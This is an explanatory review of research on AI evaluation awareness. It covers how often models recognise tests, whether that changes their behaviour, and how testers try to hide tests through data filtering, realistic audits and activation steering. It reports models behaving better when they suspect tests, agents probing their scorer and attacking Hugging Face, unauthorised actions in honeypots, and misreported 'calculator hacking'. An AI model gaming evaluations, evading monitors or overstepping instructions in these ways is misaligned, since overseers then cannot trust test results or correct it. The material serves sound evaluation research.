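| 15 reasoning models, preference cues | Below 5% in every condition for 11 of them | *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
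| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of training | From 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, alignment tasks in training | About 5% (grader awareness) | Anthropic |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the range, so no single percentage describes how aware a model is. A model has much more reason to suspect a test when a scenario is built to tempt it than when it is asked a factual question. The 80% figure comes from scenarios built to tempt the model, which *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes as alignment honeypots.

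Training can raise the rate of evaluation awareness even when nobody intends it to. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Later work by Apollo, which Li and colleagues cite, found that OpenAI's o3 had begun to reason about its tests and rewards as a result of training meant only to improve its abilities. A plausible explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning earns more reward if it works out what the grader rewards.

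Anthropic found that grader awareness in Mythos 5.1 stayed fairly constant throughout reinforcement learning, but it was high from the beginning, when the model already wrote about a grader in most attempts at long agentic coding tasks. Anthropic excluded cases where the prompt mentioned a grader, so the model was inferring that one existed. Thinking about a grader in a coding exercise is usually harmless, and Anthropic does not believe that most of these cases involved cheating. It was more concerned about alignment tasks, where a model that thinks about the grader might behave well because it thinks it is being graded.

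#### Awareness without a statement

If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it fails to recognise tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assessment that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. Anthropic counted this as an improvement but added that, according to further analysis, the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. thezvi predicted that later versions would recognise more tests and mention fewer. The prediction about mentions soon proved wrong. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this model mentioned tests more often than other recent models. One of Anthropic's audit measures showed the opposite, but the company thought that measure was wrong.

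*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated the model's awareness, partly because a monitor cannot read reasoning that never appears in the text. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In one test, a simulated user who had become heavily dependent on the model talked to it over many simulated months, and the model repeatedly encouraged the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned an evaluation, but the tool's descriptions included phrases such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

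This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, although the tool's descriptions can also be wrong. The method can't measure how common hidden awareness is, either. Anthropic applied it mostly to an early version of the model and to transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning.

### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Studies have found that some models comply with requests differently when they believe somebody is monitoring them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models and found a difference in compliance of more than one percentage point in only five.

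Stated awareness may matter even less. Knecht and colleagues found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that it had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. When they removed every transcript in which a model had mentioned a test from the experiment on user preferences, the main result hardly changed. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* found that the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about tests. That analysis covered 32,000 responses from six models, and its author had asked others to criticise it.

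Bharadwaj summarises a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The study found that newer open models mention tests more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted models' internal activations towards or away from test awareness and measured the effect on safety-related tasks. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment, in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

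Experiments that change a model's activations are better evidence of a causal effect than comparisons between transcripts. But a feature for "fake or suspicious content" probably also helps the model detect fraud, so suppressing it might make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

#### How both findings could be true

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test, even if mentioning the test has no effect on its behaviour. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* distinguishes three routes from a test to a change in behaviour. The model may write that it is in a test. It may take the test into account in its written reasoning without mentioning it. Or recognising the test may affect its behaviour without going through the written reasoning.

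When a model recognises tests without saying so, it can hide a large effect of recognition on its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognise and in 5% of those it does. It recognises 80 tests out of 100 but mentions this in only 10 of them. In those 10, it misbehaves 5% of the time. In the other 90, of which it silently recognises 70, it misbehaves about 8% of the time. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a difference of about 3 percentage points, although the true effect of recognition is 15. If the model recognised every test, the researcher would find no difference.

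A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test may refuse a harmful request because it expects the testers to want a refusal. Or it may comply because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports both tendencies. If they are equally common in a set of tests, they will cancel out in the average.

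In some transcripts from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found activations suggesting that the model had recognised a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the activations suggested that it thought the environment was a fake built to see whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. It also took unauthorised actions in scenarios that it apparently regarded as deliberate traps. Anthropic did not consider these cases signs of significant misalignment. They do suggest that a model does not always avoid a honeypot it recognises, which gives testers some reason to keep using honeypots.

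The evidence is still too mixed to settle how much recognition matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes the status of situational awareness as contested and says researchers mostly test it separately from abilities that might depend on it, such as deliberate underperformance. Testing awareness alone could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

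Testers can lose confidence in a result without proof that the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The model might have behaved the same way outside the tests, but the evaluator could not show that it would.

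In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents knew they would be scored, but this did not make them behave better. The counterfactual oracle depends on a scorer that it cannot manipulate, and agents that study their scorers are the most likely to find out whether they can manipulate them.

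## Attempts to keep a system from recognising its tests

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises its tests, testers can try to prevent it from recognising them. Researchers have tried changing the text a model learns from, the tests themselves, and the model's activations during tests. A method that appears to succeed may have removed the model's knowledge of testing, or it may only have made one test harder to recognise. It may also only have stopped the model from saying that it might be in a test. That leaves testers worse off, because the model still recognises the test and they have lost a warning sign.

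### Inferring much from little

The oldest version of the idea is *data deprivation*, a form of stunting that restricts what a system can learn about. Bostrom thought a capable system might infer much of what was withheld, but a reader commenting on *Superintelligence 13* proposed a detailed scheme. Developers would list taboo subjects, including computers, chip design and programming languages, and a simpler program would remove them from everything the AI saw or heard. The reader expected that an AI that escaped onto the internet would then need several weeks to learn hacking. A second reader objected that analysing structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence, so the AI might invent programming for itself. The first replied that the simpler program would also search the AI's memory for anything resembling code and delete or alter it. With that change, the scheme relies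 on finding and erasing what the AI infers rather than on withholding data.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is a thought experiment about how far such inference could go. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, in a pattern that people read as a binary message. The message lasts about a month and a half and contains about half a megabyte. Scientists work out that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they use further pictures, sent at ten-year intervals, to learn how the objects move. Much later they conclude that their universe is a simulation and that the senders, who stand for the developers of a boxed AI, are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid, get access to the senders' internet and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for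 the humans and three days for the senders.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But the story is fiction, and Yudkowsky decided what its scientists would discover. He also gave them an enormous amount of time and a great deal of prior knowledge of mathematics and physics. The story is a good reason not to assume that a small amount of data is safe, but it doesn't show how much a particular system would infer.

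Yudkowsky also states two limits on inference. First, one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of what a reasoner still considers possible, so 20 bits can single out at most one of about a million equally likely possibilities. Second, a reasoner can learn nothing about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. A system might infer from human history that its makers probably test it, but if they choose today's tests by rolling dice, it cannot work out the result from any amount of history. Data deprivation therefore protects arbitrary details, such as a password or a test schedule, much better than it protects the general fact that tests exist.

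### Removing text about AI from training

Developers can't train a language model on very little data without losing most of its abilities, but they can leave out a subject. The blog post *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes doing this with research on machine learning and AI alignment. To deceive its testers, a misaligned model would have to know that it is an AI, how deployment differs from training, and what its overseers want to see. If the overseers examined its activations, it would also need to know roughly how. A model could learn or infer most of this from the internet, but hardly from a small amount of unrelated text. The crudest filter would remove the main alignment research forums and every machine-learning paper on the largest preprint server. The post offers a guess that this would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material.

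In a related experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they replaced documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human intelligences negatively, which made up about 9% of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from.

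| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% documents showing AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and the model with the best results was trained without removing any text about AI. Tice and colleagues did not measure whether the filtered model was worse at recognising tests, and their filter was meant to preserve basic knowledge of AI. Their experiment therefore shows that text about AI affects which action a model chooses, but not that removing it makes a model ignorant. The figures in the last row may also be low partly because the model has learned which answer people expect.

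Even a thorough filter would not permanently keep a model from learning about its tests. A prompt or a document that the model reads while working can supply the missing facts. Training can also supply them, as when o3 began to reason about its tests after training that was meant only to improve its abilities.

Testers could find out what a filter has removed by comparing the filtered model with one trained the same way on unfiltered text. They could ask both models about testing, have both sort transcripts into tests and real use, and then repeat the sorting after giving both a page explaining how developers test models. If the filtered model did badly at first but caught up after reading the page, the filter would have removed some facts but not the ability to use them.

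The 2023 post accepts that filtering could somewhat reduce a model's general ability, but expects the loss to be small, at least for the alignment forums, because they make up a tiny fraction of the training text. It also concedes that a superintelligence might infer what the filter removed, but argues that nobody yet knows whether it could, and that the drawbacks of filtering are small enough to make it worth trying anyway.

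### Building tests from real use

Testers can also make their tests look like ordinary work without changing what the model knows. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. AISI summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them again in its test environment. Because the tasks were the same, any additional suspicion had to come from the environment.

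A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results less when the task itself prompts it. If a model suspects a test in 5% of requests to delete old files, both in tests and in real use, its behaviour in the tests is still a fair sample of its behaviour in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, went further and reused real conversations. Their procedure at OpenAI has four steps:

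1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and use those rates as a forecast for the model after release.

GPT-5.2 identified nearly all conventional tests as tests, but in the reconstructed conversations its rates on three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

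Williams and colleagues underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

Those differences are hardest to remove for agents, which read files, run programs and contact other computers. Testers can't run an unreleased model on live systems because it could do real harm there, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A judge model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of cases when the imitator had no extra resources, and in 49.5% when the imitator could consult the original session,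 a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect differences that it missed.

The method also needs records that only the developer has. When Williams and colleagues instead tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were less accurate but still better than chance.

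Rare failures are a greater problem for containment. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. A system waiting for an exceptional opportunity would find nothing to act on in an ordinary conversation, so testers have to invent such an opportunity to learn what the system would do with it.

#### Making invented situations convincing

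*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes an attempt to make simulated tests harder to recognise. An auditor model simulates the user and the tools. It drafts each message or tool result, a copy of the model under test points out whatever looks artificial, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then chooses the most realistic version.

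To measure the result, the researchers showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. The revisions raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit from 10% to 26%, but the rate rose only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, the researchers also ran each model inside the software its real users run it in. With both techniques, GPT-5.5 chose the audit 9% of the time.

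Counting what the models wrote about tests would have made the revisions look more effective. Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested less often in the revised audits, but it could still pick out the real conversation in 93% of comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, treat such prompted judgements as close to an upper bound on recognition.

Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the original audits consisted largely of drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing and being told to stand down. The more realistic audits never produced that situation, so the behaviour disappeared from the results even though the model had not changed. Sonnet 4.6 refused the blunter harmful requests in the original audits but more often complied in the realistic ones, where the requests were hidden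 in routine work. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the test covers different situations.

The copy that criticises the auditor has some influence over the test, so it could deliberately recommend changes that help other copies recognise the test and pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

These methods make a particular test harder to recognise but do not remove the model's knowledge of testing. Testers will have to repeat the work for each model that is better at noticing how tests differ from real use.

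### Suppressing recognition inside the model

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it runs by adding or subtracting a pattern of numbers associated with some concept. Testers who subtract a pattern associated with being tested hope to see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise the test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such an experiment with 14 patterns. Ten were features that researchers had found in the model's activations and labelled, for example, "Fake or suspicious content" or "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one about an AI being tested and one about an AI having a conversation. Anthropic suppressed the patterns one at a time and repeated several of its tests.

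| Test | Stated awareness, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 patterns reduced stated awareness on the honeypots. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed ten randomly chosen features. This reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disturbing the model. However, the 8–9% rate of misaligned actions was the highest of many results, and most of the patterns produced rates between 0 and 5%. Anthropic had also adjusted the steering strength to make its effects visible.

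The transcripts allow more than one explanation. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning, and Anthropic thought the steering might have damaged its ability to reason. In another, the model wrote that it was violating a policy by using data marked "do not use", and used it anyway, so it had not forgotten the rule. Anthropic also noted that the unsteered model's good behaviour need not be strategic, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested the same model and could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness, according to Fortune (2025).

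Later experiments with other models have not settled the question. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of the two models tested. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, steering towards awareness cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9% and made the model mention tests more often. Suppression may have failed to increase the bias in this model because the model rarely recognised the test to begin with.

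It is also uncertain what the patterns represent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" may therefore partly represent "somebody wants a particular answer". Steering also has practical limits. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty responses, and outside testers usually can't steer a closed model, because they have no access to its activations.

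Steering does not remove any knowledge, so the model can recognise tests again as soon as the steering stops, and people use the unsteered version. Testers could ask the steered model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. If it sorted them as well as before, the steering would probably have stopped it only from mentioning tests, not from recognising them. Testers should also check that the steered model can still recognise a fraudulent invoice.

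#### Planting misbehaviour on purpose

Redwood Research describes a more general way to check a test: plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test catches it. For example, testers could train 20 models to write insecure code only when the models judge a task to be real. If the usual tests caught 2 of them and more realistic tests caught 15, the added realism would clearly have helped. Testers could evaluate steering or filtering in the same way. The results would be less informative about a model that had become misaligned by accident, since it might rely on clues that the deliberately trained models had not learned to use.

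### Whether ignorance is desirable

Anthropic argued in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world. Testers also need to see it act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations, which they can't do if it recognises them as tests. The 2023 blog post goes further and recommends that the model know as little as possible about itself, about people and about how people might control it.

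The main objection is that useful work requires much of this knowledge. Several plans for making AI safe rely on AI systems to help with the research, and a system that has never read about alignment would be a poor assistant. The post proposes filtering the training data first, testing the model while it is ignorant of alignment, and teaching it about alignment only if it passes. But that teaching would change the model after it was tested. If the model had a harmful goal but lacked the knowledge to pursue it, the tests might find nothing, and the later training would supply that knowledge.

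A model's suspicion that a situation is fake can also protect people. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that when a real situation seems outlandish to a model, it is safer for the model to question it than to play along. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine that was poisoning the drinking water of nearby villages. The normal model recognised the test and refused. With its "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model continued to maximise production after learning that people were falling ill. If the mine had been real, the normal model would have mistaken it for a test but done much less harm.

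Keeping a model ignorant may also require deceiving it. As a fallback, the 2023 post suggests training models on plausible but subtly wrong text about alignment. The reader who proposed the list of taboo subjects would have altered the AI's inputs and memories. When another reader objected that this fitted badly with forbidding the AI to lie, he answered that the AI would sincerely report what it believed, and that people who needed the truth could check the logs. The overseers therefore could not rely on the AI's answers, even if it never lied.

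The model would also have less reason to rely on its overseers. If testers write "this system is live" in every test because real operators write it too, the sentence is equally common in tests and in real use. By Bayes' rule, it should then not change the model's estimate of whether it is being tested. An operator who urgently needs the model to stop because a system really is live has no way to say so that the model has reason to believe. Tests built from real conversations largely avoid this problem because testers do not have to add false statements.

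An AI research assistant has to know how developers test AI systems, but not whether its current task is a test, so developers may be able to give it useful work and still test it validly. They could tell the model openly that some of its tasks are tests. This works only if the tests are convincing, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognise most invented situations when asked to compare them with real ones.

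How much effort developers should put into making tests resemble real use depends on how strongly recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that longer audits uncovered more misbehaviour than more realistic ones at a similar cost. They consider longer audits better for finding misbehaviour in current models, which they think rarely game their tests, and realistic audits better for anyone who suspects that a model does.
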